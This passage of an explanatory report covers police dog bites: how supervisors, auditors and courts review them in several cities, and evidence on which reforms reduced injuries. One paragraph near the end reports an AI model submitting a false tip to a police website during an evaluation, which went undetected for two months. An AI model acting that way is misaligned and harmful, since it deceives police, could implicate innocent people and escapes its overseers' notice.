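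The army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said it did not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The error rate and the 20-second checks were described to a journalist by anonymous officers, so they remain disputed.

Later reporting supports the part about civilians. The New York Times found in December 2024 that on the first day of the war, the army had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

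If the officers' account is right, better software would address only one of two problems. An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and a more accurate system or a slower check could reduce that number. But the families of correctly identified militants died under a limit on civilian deaths that commanders had chosen. The officers could follow every instruction and still cause that harm, as handlers could with the bites that Indianapolis's policy allowed. A lower limit would have protected those families no matter how accurate Lavender was.

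## Whether supervisors, investigators and courts catch bad handling

A limit on force protects people only if someone notices when a handler exceeds it. After a police dog bites someone, supervisors, investigators and courts may each review the case, using different evidence to answer different questions.

| Who reviews the bite | What they usually have | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| The handler's supervisor | The handler's report, sometimes with photographs or video | Whether the report is complete and the bite followed policy |
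| A police review board or internal affairs | The supervisor's file and further interviews | Whether the handler broke policy |
| An outside investigator or auditor | Police files, interviews and expert advice | Whether there was misconduct or a wider failure |
| A prosecutor and a criminal court | Evidence that a court will admit | Whether the handler committed a crime |
| A civil court | Evidence from both sides | Whether the handler or the city owes the injured person money |

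People outside the police department normally learn of a case only if someone in the department passes it on, the injured person complains or sues, or a reporter obtains the footage.

### Fifty-two reports in New Orleans

In 2010, at the city's request, the U.S. Department of Justice investigated the New Orleans police. Its investigators read 52 dog-bite reports from January 2009 to March 2010 and found every one deficient. The reports used stock phrases such as "made physical contact". None described how severe the wounds were, and nobody had photographed them. Handlers didn't have to write their own accounts, so the investigators couldn't tell where the sergeant who approved the reports got the facts.

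A supervisor could have seen the unit's problems without any reports. While the investigators were visiting, one dog attacked its handler twice in a few hours, and police dogs had bitten New Orleans officers at least three other times since the previous December. Many handlers could not call back a dog that was running at a decoy, and most had never tried the exercise. The unit had no record of any of its dogs ever passing a certification test. The investigators thought the unit's supervisor seemed dedicated, but he didn't know what training the dogs had received.

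When investigators asked the police department for its dogs' bite ratio, the department reported 41 bites in 109 deployments, or 38 per cent. This made the dogs look safer, because the ratio should have been based on apprehensions, not deployments. The department had already calculated that its dogs bit people in more than 68 per cent of apprehensions, over twice the rate the investigators expected of a well-run unit.

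Police Magazine's *New Orleans PD Suspends K-9 Apprehensions* (2010) reports that the police superintendent suspended the use of dogs for arrests in October 2010. The Department of Justice published its findings five months later. Its investigators had been able to watch the dogs work, but for most other kinds of force they relied on police reports, which they warned probably understated the problems.

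### Why Seattle's inspector general audited the dog unit

Seattle had far more oversight than New Orleans. A Force Review Board examined intentional bites, a separate office investigated misconduct, and a federal court was supervising the department's reforms. The city's inspector general, who audits the police independently, sat in on the board's discussions of several bites. The discussions revealed that the board and the dog unit's commanders disagreed about what the dog policy allowed, and that officers outside the unit didn't know its tactics. These meetings led to the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Audit of SPD Patrol Canine Teams* (2020).

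Some of the confusion came from the department's deputy chief, who in 2019 wrote a temporary directive on dogs, and then a new policy, largely without the staff who normally write policies. The directive seemed to set stricter conditions for using a dog on a lead than off it, although a loose dog is more likely to bite. The deputy chief also told handlers they could deploy dogs in misdemeanour domestic violence cases, but the written directive didn't allow this when the offence was non-violent.

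The new policy left similar gaps. It listed crimes that justified a deployment but didn't specify whether a warrant for one of them was enough. If a sergeant approved a deployment that the board later judged improper, it was unclear whether the sergeant or the handler was at fault. Handlers found the deputy chief's spoken explanations clear, but their captain and an assistant chief warned them that investigators or a court might go by the written text.

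Handlers told the auditors that they had almost stopped deploying their dogs because they were afraid of breaking the rules by accident. But deployments had begun to fall in August 2018, before the directive, after a bite that led to a misconduct investigation. Scrutiny had changed what handlers did, though some thought it had made searches more dangerous for officers.

### What Seattle's supervisors missed

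The auditors found that supervisors had kept two dogs on patrol, one for about 16 months and the other for about 9, although neither reliably confronted suspects. In one exercise, an officer playing a suspect slapped a dog's muzzle and it didn't react, even though its handler was urging it to bite. A dog that won't bite on command can still put people at risk. One trainer told the auditors that an anxious dog is more likely to bite when nobody wants it to. Officers counting on such a dog may also have to resort to a gun.

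Outside trainers and the unit's own handlers had warned the sergeant in charge of training. The lieutenant who made the final decisions about dogs had no previous experience with them and depended on that sergeant to tell him about problems. The unit finally took both dogs off patrol in December 2019. One returned in April 2020 after meeting the unit's own targets but was off duty again by May.

In this part of the audit, the handlers recognised the danger before their supervisors acted on it, which is some support for relying on handlers. The case for relying on testing is weaker, because both dogs had passed the quarterly tests the auditors examined.

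The unit's records would not have alerted a more senior officer to bad handling. The auditors found 9,910 training records that no supervisor had approved, including some that listed a negative number of hours. Nine of the 11 teams they checked had failed to renew their outside certification every two years, and the average gap was six years.

The unit reported a bite ratio of 3 per cent for 2019, but its arrest count included cases in which the dog never left the car. In a sample of 31 claimed arrests, the auditors found evidence that a dog played an active part in 68 per cent. Using only the patrol officers' reports, they could confirm this for three arrests, or 10 per cent.

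If those shares held for all the unit's arrests, the ratio would be about 4 per cent (3 ÷ 0.68) on the first count and about 31 per cent (3 ÷ 0.097) on the second. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because the sample included only cases with several dogs and patrol officers often left the dog out of their reports. The department had recorded only 33 bites in five and a half years, so the auditors thought the true ratio was low. Even so, a supervisor who trusted the reported 3 per cent would not have known how weak the evidence for it was.

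The count of 33 also left out accidental bites, which Seattle didn't classify as force or send to the Force Review Board. So the board didn't see cases where a dog bit the wrong person. The auditors pointed out that the department investigates an accidental gunshot the same way as any other shot. A later New Orleans dog policy includes accidental bites in the bite ratio.

Bites that did reach the board took a long time to produce an answer:

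| Average time after the incident | Days |
|---|---|
| Force Review Board meets | 80 |
| Misconduct investigation ends | 149 |
| Decision on discipline, if investigators uphold the complaint | 299 |

Investigators upheld complaints over three incidents. The second and third happened before the first investigation had finished, so its result came too late to serve as a warning. A thorough investigation can take 299 days, long enough for a handler to repeat a mistake many times.

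Police managers agreed to all 15 of the auditors' recommendations and promised to carry out most of them by the end of 2020. The recommendations included clearer rules, regular group training and a proper bite ratio. The auditors did not recommend using dogs less, and they praised the handlers' professionalism.

### Salt Lake City after one video

Salt Lake City's supervisors could check a handler's account against body camera footage, but a newspaper prompted the department to look again. Officer Nickolas Pearce had ordered his dog to bite Jeffery Ryans. Pearce's lawyer said supervisors had reviewed that case and another of Pearce's without expressing concern, and that prosecutors had seen both when they considered charges against the people bitten, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake City officer charged with another felony* (2021).

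The district attorney, Sim Gill, gave a different impression in a statement published in Gephardt Daily's *Mayor Mendenhall stands by suspension of SLCPD K-9 unit* (2020). He said his office had learned of a serious injury caused by a dog only when the Tribune reported it on 11 August 2020, three and a half months after the dog bit Ryans. Both statements could be true if prosecutors had first read the file only for evidence against Ryans.

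The police then audited their dog bites since January 2018. According to Eppolito, in *Audit finds more incidents after police dog bites Black man*, they found 27 and referred 18 to the district attorney. The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) gives the figures by year:

| Year | Bites | Referred to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | 4 |
| 2019 | 10 | 5 |
| 2020, to September | 11 | 9 |
| **Total** | **27** | **18** |

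Two-thirds is a large share, even considering that a referral only asks a prosecutor to consider charges and that a police chief facing public anger has a reason to refer doubtful cases. It is hard to explain unless supervisors had looked too briefly at some of these bites or had accepted conduct that the department could no longer defend in public. The department later extended the audit to 34 bites over four years and referred 19 in total, The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) reported that October.

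Gill asked for every bite, including those the police had found acceptable. One of these, which the police had seen no need to refer, led to a second felony charge against Pearce. In 2019 a woman had stayed in a car that police thought was stolen, with her hands out of the window. Prosecutors alleged that Pearce lifted his dog so that it could bite her arm. The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reports that a judge dismissed the charge at a preliminary hearing, so it did not go to trial.

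Internal discipline was slow and had little effect. The department found only after Pearce's 2024 trial that he had used excessive force on a burglary suspect. FOX 13 reports that a captain then chose not to discipline him, writing that using the dog had been the safest and most effective way to make the arrest. Even when reviewers find a violation, someone else may decide not to punish it.

A single newspaper report started the review, which no supervisor had asked for. Gill also asked police agencies outside the city for their cases, and the West Valley police submitted 25, according to Deseret News (2020).

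### A bite without warning in Manitoba

Shortly after 3 am on 3 June 2025, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police in Dauphin, Manitoba, were looking for a suicidal man who had left a hotel. Officers used a drone and a dog, and found him in dense bush (Gillingham, *Dauphin RCMP Arrest Investigation Done*). They didn't identify themselves or call out before the handler sent the dog forward. The dog tore a deep, triangular wound in the man's calf, and he needed stitches and intravenous antibiotics (Adamski, 2026, *No charges after man in mental health crisis bitten by police dog*).

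The province's Independent Investigation Unit, which investigates serious injuries involving police, took over the same day. It interviewed the man and treated the handler as the subject of the investigation and three other officers as witnesses, according to mySteinbach's *IIU concludes investigation into serious injuries related to RCMP arrest in Dauphin*. The handler had written that he feared an ambush. An independent expert concluded that the evidence did not justify the handler's actions. The unit called those actions concerning and asked prosecutors to consider charges, but the prosecutors replied that the case did not meet the standard for prosecution. The unit closed the case in November 2026, according to ChrisD.ca's *No Charges After Manitoba Mountie Allows Dog to Bite Man Without Warning* (2026).

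The outside review worked in one important respect, because the investigators didn't simply accept the handler's explanation. But they were considering criminal charges, and a handler can use very poor judgement without committing a crime that prosecutors can prove. His claim that he feared an ambush was hard to disprove, since nobody else could know what he had felt. Retraining or discipline would have required less proof, but the decision was up to the police force.

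Juries can be reluctant to convict even when prosecutors bring charges. In Michigan in 2020, a state trooper's dog bit a driver who had broken his hip when he crashed into a tree after a chase. Prosecutors argued that the trooper let the bite continue for nearly four minutes, although the man was surrendering and couldn't flee. A jury acquitted the trooper in 2023, according to Police Magazine's *MI Trooper Acquitted of Assault in K-9 Bite Case* (2023).

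### When an accidental bite is not a "seizure"

People bitten by police dogs in the United States can sue for a violation of their constitutional rights, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Most such claims rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police seize someone only when they stop that person by means they intentionally applied. An innocent bystander may therefore find it harder to sue than a suspect would.

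If a dog jumps out of a police car and bites a passer-by, a judge may find that no seizure took place because the handler did not intentionally use the dog against that person, and so never consider whether the handler was careless. In *Dunigan v. Noble* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected a woman's Fourth Amendment claim because the officer had not meant the dog to bite her.

The result can be different if the handler sent the dog to search. In *Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998), a dog searching a Maryland house for a burglar bit a resident who had been asleep. Another appeals court treated the bite as a seizure because the officer had sent the dog to find and seize whoever was inside and had intended a bite, though he was wrong about who was there.

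Under this distinction, a handler who loses all control of a dog may be less vulnerable to a constitutional claim than one who deliberately sends it into a building. This has some logic, because the Fourth Amendment restricts deliberate uses of state power, and a bystander may still be able to sue for negligence under state law. But a department that learns only from constitutional lawsuits could overlook its most serious failures of control.

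### Qualified immunity

An officer who violated someone's rights may still avoid paying damages through qualified immunity, which protects officials unless existing law had clearly established that conduct like theirs was illegal. The doctrine is meant to avoid punishing officers for failing to predict what a court will decide.

Judges sometimes grant police officers immunity from a lawsuit unless an earlier case with very similar facts found the conduct illegal. In *Baxter v. Bracy* (2018), a burglary suspect in Nashville claimed that police released a dog on him while he sat with his hands raised. An earlier decision had condemned using a dog on a suspect who had surrendered by lying down. The appeals court thought the earlier case was too different for the officers to have known from it that their conduct was illegal, and granted them immunity.

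Appeals courts reached different results in two dog cases in 2024. In *Rosenbaum v. City of San Jose*, a man alleged that officers let a dog bite him for more than 20 seconds after he had surrendered and was lying on his stomach with his arms outstretched. The court refused immunity because earlier cases had clearly established that this was illegal. In *Irish v. McNamara*, a dog bit another law enforcement officer by mistake. The court granted the handler immunity because no precedent had clearly established that such a bite was a seizure.

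The Supreme Court made a broader change in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case about a fatal shooting at a traffic stop. It ruled that judges must consider all the circumstances leading up to a use of force, not just the moment of danger. This should make it easier to argue that a handler acted unreasonably before a bite, for instance by giving no warning. The decision doesn't remove qualified immunity, though, and the Court did not decide how much it matters if an officer helped create the danger.

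### Supervisors who ignore warning signs

When a city's officer violates someone's rights, federal civil rights law makes the city liable only if the injured person shows that the city's own policy or deliberate indifference caused the harm. In *Kerr v. City of West Palm Beach* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the Florida city liable for inadequately training and supervising its dog unit.

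An expert testified that, on average, fewer than 30 per cent of apprehensions by a properly trained and supervised unit should end in a bite. West Palm Beach's dogs bit in more than half, and the city had no adequate system for monitoring them. The Department of Justice later cited the expert's testimony in New Orleans as part of the basis for its own 30 per cent benchmark, so that figure partly reflects an opinion about what a good unit can achieve.

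*Kerr* gives supervisors a reason to act before a lawsuit. A city that calculated its own bite ratio at 68 per cent, as New Orleans did, would struggle to claim it had no warning. Seattle's auditors cited *Kerr* when they explained why police should keep checking their dogs' performance. But an injured person needs records to prove a pattern, and the police department usually holds them. If it reports accidental bites separately or inflates its arrest count, the pattern becomes harder to see.

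### What independent records change

Reviewers at every level depend heavily on the handler's account. The handler may not have seen the bite begin, or may dishonestly leave out important facts, as Morteza Amiri did in Antioch. Prosecutors there learned much more from his messages to colleagues than from his report.

Independent records help most when they show details that a report would leave vague. In Louisville, federal investigators found that an officer let his dog bite a man's foot for 20 seconds before ordering it to let go, and that the dog then held on for another 25 seconds (Louisville Public Media, 2023). These times show how much of the bite was the officer's choice, which calls for discipline or better judgement, and how much was the dog's disobedience, which calls for more training or a different dog.

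But recording a bite is only the first step towards correcting bad handling. A reviewer also has to look at the record and recognise the problem, and someone with authority has to act:

*chance of correction = revealed × reviewed × recognised × acted on*

As an invented example, suppose that handlers' reports reveal the problem in 20 per cent of bad bites, and that each of the three later steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the one before it has. The chance that a bad bite leads to correction is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 10 per cent. If video revealed the problem every time, the chance would rise to 51 per cent. In this example, cameras would make review five times as effective but still leave almost half of bad bites uncorrected.

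Video also has gaps. A camera on the handler's chest can't film around the corner where the dog has found someone, and it can't show whether the handler was really afraid. The police may control what the public sees. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that Salt Lake City had released footage of the 19 bites the city considered questionable, while the district attorney was reviewing 34.

A machine can keep a fuller record than a body camera, including every command it receives and every action it takes, but someone still has to find the important entry, which may be one among millions. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

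The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. If police had believed it, they might have questioned or detained an innocent person. Someone bitten by a police dog knows immediately and can complain, but a person implicated by a false tip may never learn why the police came. Catching such errors therefore depends even more on the people who run the system, who may be reluctant to report their own failures.

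A company could reduce the delay by having software flag any attempt to contact the police and send the log to an independent reviewer. Anthropic took a more direct step by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which stops a model from reaching a police website during a test even if nobody is reading the log.

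## Which policy changes reduced injuries

Identifying a bad bite helps prevent another only if the department then makes a change that works. To find out which changes work, researchers have to count injuries before and after a change and rule out other causes of any difference. The most careful study of this kind comes from Salt Lake City, which stopped using dogs against suspects altogether. Older records from Los Angeles and Brisbane show much larger reductions, but it's harder to tell what caused them.

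### Salt Lake City after August 2020

Salt Lake City's mayor suspended the use of police dogs against suspects on 12 August 2020, without advance notice. The day before, the city's main newspaper had published footage of a dog biting Jeffery Ryans. Police could still use dogs to search for drugs and track people.

Adams, Mourtgos and colleagues (2023) treated the suspension as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing suddenly enough to allow a before-and-after comparison. Their paper, *De-fanged*, doesn't name the city, but the date and description it gives match Salt Lake City. It tests three claims about felony arrests. If dogs protect officers, as police believe, officer injuries should have risen after the suspension. If dogs add to suspects' injuries and make people resist, as critics believe, suspect injuries and resistance should have fallen.

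The method was an interrupted time series, which estimates where the existing trend was heading and then checks whether the figures left that path after the change. A simple version for monthly figures is

*injury rate = a + bt + cA + dAs*

Here *t* is the month, *a* is the rate at the start and *b* is the trend before the suspension. *A* is 0 before the suspension and 1 after it, and *s* is the number of months since the suspension. *c* measures any immediate jump in injuries, and *d* measures any gradual drift. Adams and colleagues looked for both immediate and long-term effects using Bayesian statistics, which give a probability for each possible size of an effect.

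The study found no clear change in officer injuries, suspect injuries or resistance. Mourtgos summarises the result as no "statistical increase" in any of the three, and told Undark that it was "null across the board".

This team seems unlikely to have wanted to get rid of police dogs. Ian Adams, the lead author, is a former handler who once headed Utah's Fraternal Order of Police, and he thanked his old police dog, Pyro, in the acknowledgements. Scott Mourtgos was a serving Salt Lake City officer. Adams had expected to find some effect, while Mourtgos had expected none.

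The result is evidence against the worst predictions. The president of the police union had told The Salt Lake Tribune that the suspension was "very dangerous not just for the officer, but the public". The study cites a survey of 255 officers in which 91 per cent called dogs important or very important for protecting officers. If dogs had been preventing a large share of officers' injuries, those injuries should have risen noticeably after August 2020.

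### One bite a month among hundreds of arrests

The study could easily have missed a smaller effect. Salt Lake City had seven police dogs, which had bitten 27 people in the 31 months before the suspension, or a little under one a month. Police make far more felony arrests than that each month, and suspects get hurt in many other ways.

As a made-up example, suppose that 15 suspects a month are injured in felony arrests without a dog, and dogs injure one more. Withdrawing the dogs would lower the expected total from 16 to 15, but a monthly count of that size typically varies by about 4 (the square root of 16) through chance. Researchers would need about ten years of records before the change and another ten after it for a difference of one injury a month to be twice the typical error from chance. The study could therefore have found no effect even if injuries to suspects fell by the full number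 of bites that stopped.

An injury rate also doesn't show how bad each injury was. Adams told Undark that he would rather be shocked with a Taser every day for the rest of his life than be bitten, because a Taser causes five seconds of discomfort and he still has scars from dogs. *The Police Canine Bite* (McCauley, Barker and colleagues, 2008) used hospital visits to compare the types of force police use, and found that dogs were much more likely to injure people than batons, stun guns or impact projectiles such as beanbag rounds. If Salt Lake City's officers used those weapons instead of dogs, suspects may have suffered milder injuries even if just as many were hurt.

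Adams suggested that officers may have stayed safe because, without a dog, they no longer took the same risks. They may have waited behind cover until a suspect came out, which would be a good result, or they may have let some dangerous people go, who would not appear in a study of arrests. The suspension also came during a pandemic and a summer of protests against the police, either of which could have changed how officers and suspects behaved.

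Neither Adams nor Mourtgos thinks the result justifies disbanding dog units. Mourtgos said it would be "reckless, irresponsible, and unscientific" to make policy from a single study. Madalyn Wasilczuk drew nearly the opposite lesson, asking why cities should risk even a few deaths for dogs that don't substantially improve safety. Police Chief Magazine's *All Bark and No Empirical Bite* describes recent research on police dogs as contradicting long-held convictions on both sides.

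Adams and Wasilczuk mostly agree about the data but disagree about who has the burden of proof. Ben Green's proposed standard for government algorithms would require an agency to show that a risky system is worth using before it uses it. Under that standard, a study that looked for a benefit and found none counts against the police. The more usual standard requires critics to show that a change is safe, and one null result from one city is then a weak reason to make the change.

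### Twenty bites and three bite ratios

Most of the other evidence comes from departments' own counts, often reported as bite ratios. A bite ratio can fall sharply without any drop in the number of people hurt, and it can rise even when that number falls.

Suppose a department's dogs take part in 100 apprehensions a year and bite 20 people. The department then starts including in its apprehension count 60 people who gave up as soon as they saw a dog. A second department with the same initial figures changes how it uses its dogs. It stops sending them to minor offences, which accounted for 60 of its 100 apprehensions and 6 of the 20 people bitten.

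| | Apprehensions | Bites | Bite ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Counts 60 more surrenders | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Stops using dogs for minor offences | 40 | 14 | 35% |

The first department seems to have improved, but its dogs hurt as many people as before. The second department's dogs bite six fewer people a year, yet it seems to have got much worse, and a rule like Worcester's would now require it to review its dog unit. A department that narrows its list of offences should expect a similar result, because the people it stops sending dogs after are often the ones who would have surrendered. The number of bites is a better measure of the effect of such a change, and the number of serious injuries is better still.

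### Three departments before and after

These departments have counts of bites from before and after a change:

| Department and change | Bites before | Bites after | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police: new staff and supervision from about 1990, then find and bark and bilingual warnings from 1992 | About 350 a year | About 35 a year | Publicity led suspects to surrender sooner |
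| Los Angeles County sheriff: closer supervision, 1995 | 45 in 1994 | 31 in 1995 | Fewer searches and arrests; chance |
| Brisbane: outside review in 2000, then new rules and bite reviews | 46 in ten months of 2000 | 20 to 26 a year, 2001–06 | An exceptional year; a few handlers |

The Los Angeles police improved the most, from a very bad starting point. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Finds Mixed Results in Curbing Police Dog Bites* reports that in 1989 the 15 or 16 officers in the city's dog unit made about 650 arrests and put 100 people in hospital. The thousands of officers on ordinary patrol made about 300,000 arrests and put about 70 people in hospital. The dog unit's arrests were harder than most because it pursued people who had fled and hidden, but that can hardly explain why 15 per cent of its arrests put someone in hospital, compared with roughly 0.02 per cent for patrol officers.

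Around 1990, after complaints and lawsuits, the department put a well-regarded lieutenant, Peter Durhman, in charge of reforming the unit. It took some dogs away from their handlers, moved some handlers out and wrote its procedures into a manual for the first time. Willie Williams, who became police chief in 1992, switched the dogs from bite and hold to find and bark. Officers also began routinely warning suspects in English and Spanish. By 1993 the dogs were biting a few dozen people a year. Donald Cook, a lawyer who sued police over dog bites, said bites fell from 350 a year to about 35 and that the problem had been very easy to stop.

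The department's bite ratio also fell, but the sources don't seem to agree on the figures. The Los Angeles Times reported a drop from one in four to under one in ten, but its own count of 300 bites in 650 arrests gives a starting ratio of 46 per cent. Law Officer's *Study Finds Long Beach K9s Bite Less Than LAPD and LASD* quotes the department's chief dog trainer, who remembered a drop from 45–55 per cent to 15–25 per cent. It also cites a ratio of 81 per cent for 1990 from Campbell, Berk and Fyfe's *Deployment of Violence* (1998). All these sources show a high ratio in 1990 or soon after, but someone could combine their figures to describe the improvement as a fall from 25 to 20 per cent or from 81 to 10.

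The number of bites fell tenfold, which is far too large a drop to be chance and doesn't depend on who counts as apprehended. It is less clear which changes caused it. Bites had already been falling for more than a year when the dogs switched to find and bark, so the new handlers and supervisors probably contributed.

Donn Yarnall, who had helped found the unit, gave none of the reforms much credit. He said the unit's basic philosophy had never changed, and he thought suspects had read about the injuries and started giving up when the dogs arrived. Commander Scott LaChasse, who had helped carry out the reforms, partly agreed. They may be right that people surrendered sooner, but the new warnings were meant to make people do that, so more surrenders would be one way the policy worked.

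### The sheriff's dogs as a comparison

The county sheriff's department offers a rough check on Yarnall's explanation. Its dogs worked in the same region, and people it was looking for would have seen the same news reports. But it kept bite and hold, and until the middle of the decade it resisted calls to overhaul its dog unit. If publicity had been enough to stop people being bitten, bites by the sheriff's dogs should have collapsed too. The department's figures show that they didn't:

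| Year | Searches | Apprehensions | Bites | Bite ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1,030 | 225 | 51 | 22.7% |
| 1993 | 940 | 179 | 42 | 23.5% |
| 1994 | 922 | 183 | 45 | 24.6% |
| 1995 | 841 | 151 | 31 | 20.5% |

This is good evidence that something the city police did made a difference. The comparison isn't exact, since the sheriff's dogs covered different terrain and worked around the clock, while the city's worked only at night. The sheriff's officials also complained that the city lowered its ratio by sending dogs after car thieves, many of whom gave up easily. At the time, the sheriff didn't usually consider car theft serious enough to use a dog. The complaint is a fair criticism of the ratio, but catching more car thieves can't explain why the city's dogs began biting about 315 fewer people a year.

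In 1995 the sheriff's department began to supervise its unit more closely, after repeated criticism from Merrick Bobb, the lawyer who monitored it for the county. Bites fell from 45 to 31. If nothing had changed, a fall that large would happen by chance about one year in fifteen. The dogs also caught 32 fewer suspects, which accounts for about 8 of the 14 fewer bites. Only about 6 came from the dogs biting a smaller share of the suspects they caught. At the 1994 share, the year's 151 apprehensions would have led to about 37 bites.

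If officers could safely arrest the 32 people another day, a smaller dog unit prevents injuries with little downside. But if the 32 included armed robbers, the change also put the public at some risk. The department reported no added injuries to its officers.

The gains didn't last. Fox News' *K-9 Unit Attacks on Latinos and Blacks on Rise* (2013) reports that the sheriff's dogs bit 39 Latino and Black people in 2004 and 51 in 2012. The 2012 figure for those two groups alone was as high as the 1992 total for everyone. Bobb's 2013 report also found that the share of apprehensions that involved a bite had "trebled in recent years", according to Public Radio East's *In Los Angeles County It's Bark and Hold vs. Find and Bite* (2013).

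The bite ratio trebled while bites rose by about a third, so apprehensions must have fallen by more than half if both figures cover roughly the same years. The sheriff's dogs may have been catching far fewer people and biting most of those they caught. Bobb strongly recommended that the department reduce both the total number of bites and the bite ratio (SCVNews' *Report Notes Improvement but Criticizes Sheriff's Education, K9 Programs* (2013)). It makes sense to ask for both, because a department could meet either target alone by changing how often it uses its dogs.

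By the time of the relapse, Bobb had been reporting on the department as an outside monitor for about twenty years. Regular public reports were evidently not enough to keep the number down.

### Brisbane's bad year

The dog squad in Brisbane, Queensland, recorded 46 bites between March and December 2000, equivalent to about 55 a year. From 2001 to 2006, it recorded between 20 and 26 bites each year, an average of 23.5. The squad had 17 patrol dog teams throughout.

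State investigators noticed a surge in complaints about dog bites in 2000. After they reviewed the cases and gave the police their findings, the police wrote a new handbook and set up a committee to look at every reported bite. In a later review, the Crime and Misconduct Commission gave these reforms much of the credit.

When investigators act because of an unusually bad year, the next year will often be better whatever they do. Chance can't explain the whole fall, since a squad with 23.5 bites a year would average about 20 in ten months and would almost never record 46. But something else about 2000 may have been unusual. The squad's records begin in March 2000, so it is unknown whether 1998 or 1999 was more like 2000 or 2001.

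The fall also came too early for the handbook to have caused it. Bites had already dropped by more than half in 2001, and the police didn't ratify the handbook until 2002. In Los Angeles, bites were falling before the switch to find and bark, and in Seattle, handlers began sending out their dogs less often after a misconduct investigation, before any new directive. Handlers in all three cities seem to have become more careful once they knew that somebody was looking into their bites. Cook said of the lawsuits at the sheriff's department that "the message was 'Stop it,'" and he thought handlers there had become more careful for the same reason.

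The figures for complaints show a bigger improvement than those for bites, but they are less reliable. Across Queensland, complaints about dog bites fell from 33 in 1999–2000 to 12 in 2005–06. The number of people who complained of several bites fell from 23 to 3, and the number of complainants aged 16 or under fell from 9 to 1. Until around 2001, officers in some districts visited people who had been bitten and asked whether they wanted to complain. Ending these visits would by itself have reduced the number of complaints.

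The increase in offers of medical help is easier to connect with a particular rule. The new policy required handlers to find out whether the dog had injured anyone and to offer medical help. The share of complainants who reported being offered help rose from 55 per cent in 1999–2000 to 100 per cent in 2005–06. The rule can keep an infection or a slow bleed from getting worse, though it doesn't prevent bites. It is also easy to follow, because the handler has one definite thing to do after the danger has passed.

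A department could also try to reduce incidents by looking closely at a few handlers before it rewrites the rules for everyone. In Queensland in 2005–06, 4 of the state's 58 handlers accounted for 27 of its 73 reported incidents. The other 54 averaged 0.85 each. If the four had matched that average, the state would have had about 24 fewer reported incidents, a drop of about a third. However, some of the four may have had more dangerous work, and one handler was known to report every scratch and nudge. The Los Angeles police also focused on individual handlers when they moved some out of the unit.

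### Does find and bark reduce injuries?

Los Angeles is the most commonly cited example of success with find and bark, although its police had earlier tried the method and abandoned it as ineffective. Support also comes from H. Range Hutson, whose 1997 study of people treated for police dog bites in a jail-ward emergency department supplied the injury figures given earlier. In *EDs are seeing more K-9 dog bites*, an article for emergency staff, he says there are "clearly a lot more injuries from the bite and hold technique" and that they are more severe.

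Hutson's patients came to a Los Angeles hospital between 1988 and 1993, when the city's police replaced handlers, tightened supervision, introduced warnings and changed the dogs' training. His findings therefore largely reflect the effects of the same reforms on hospital patients, and they can't separate the effect of the training from that of the other changes. Unlike police counts, they include a doctor's record of how badly people were hurt.

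The criminologist Charles Mesloh found the opposite in a 2006 study of Florida police dogs. Dogs trained to find and bark bit people more often than dogs trained to bite and hold.

Both findings could be true, because the studies measured different things. Suppose two hypothetical departments each make 100 apprehensions with dogs. The bite-and-hold dogs bite 20 people and seriously injure 10 of them. The find-and-bark dogs bite 25 people but seriously injure only 5. The second department would look worse in a study that counts bites, like Mesloh's, but better in one that counts serious injuries treated in hospital. Find-and-bark dogs may cause fewer serious injuries because the handler has time to catch up while the dog barks, and a handler who is present when a bite begins can end it sooner.

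Find and bark may also work well in some departments and badly in others. The Crime and Misconduct Commission notes that it generally takes more training. A dog that has not fully learned it may bark and then bite as soon as the person flinches. William Thompson, a sergeant in the sheriff's dog unit, told the Los Angeles Times that a dog will bite someone who moves, whichever method its department uses. If that is true of most dogs in the field, find and bark protects only people who can keep still while a dog barks at them. Los Angeles changed its handlers and supervisors at about the same time as its training, so its dogs may have been better trained than most.

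Departments are also hard to compare because they choose their own methods. One that adopts find and bark after several lawsuits may be stricter in other ways too. Another may have a high bite ratio because it sends dogs only after dangerous people, who are more likely to fight. A fair test would train similar dogs in each method within one department, send them to the same kinds of call and compare serious injuries per search. Counting per search matters because find-and-bark dogs might let more people escape, and a count per apprehension would leave those people out.

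Current evidence gives a department that already has good supervisors and plenty of training time some reason to try the find-and-bark method, but the method is unlikely to fix a badly run unit.

### Comparing one city with another

Cities already have different policies, but differences in how much their police dogs bite may have other causes. KTVU's *K-9s in question* found that police dogs in San Jose bit more people than those of any other department in the San Francisco Bay Area. San Jose is also the region's most populous city, which could explain the higher count even if its dogs are no more likely to bite. Law Officer reports that Long Beach's dogs bit less than those of either the Los Angeles police or the sheriff, but the three departments may differ in the crimes they handle, the searches they conduct and how they define an apprehension.

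KTVU reported that many Bay Area departments let officers use a dog to find and bite someone simply because they suspect the person of a felony. The same departments often require an imminent threat before an officer can use a baton or Taser, although McCauley and colleagues found that dogs are more likely to injure people. An officer who isn't allowed to use a baton or Taser may therefore still be allowed to send a dog, as in the Salt Lake City Burger King case.

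Raising the threshold for using dogs to at least that for Tasers would remove this oddity. To show that it also reduced injuries, a researcher would need a city that changed its threshold and little else.

### Which changes have the best support

The most direct evidence supports withdrawing dogs from arrests. If officers obey the order, bites during arrests stop, whatever the dogs' training or the handlers' judgement. Researchers have studied this change in only one city, which had seven dogs, and found no large rise in other injuries afterwards. The results might differ in a department that deals with many more armed suspects.

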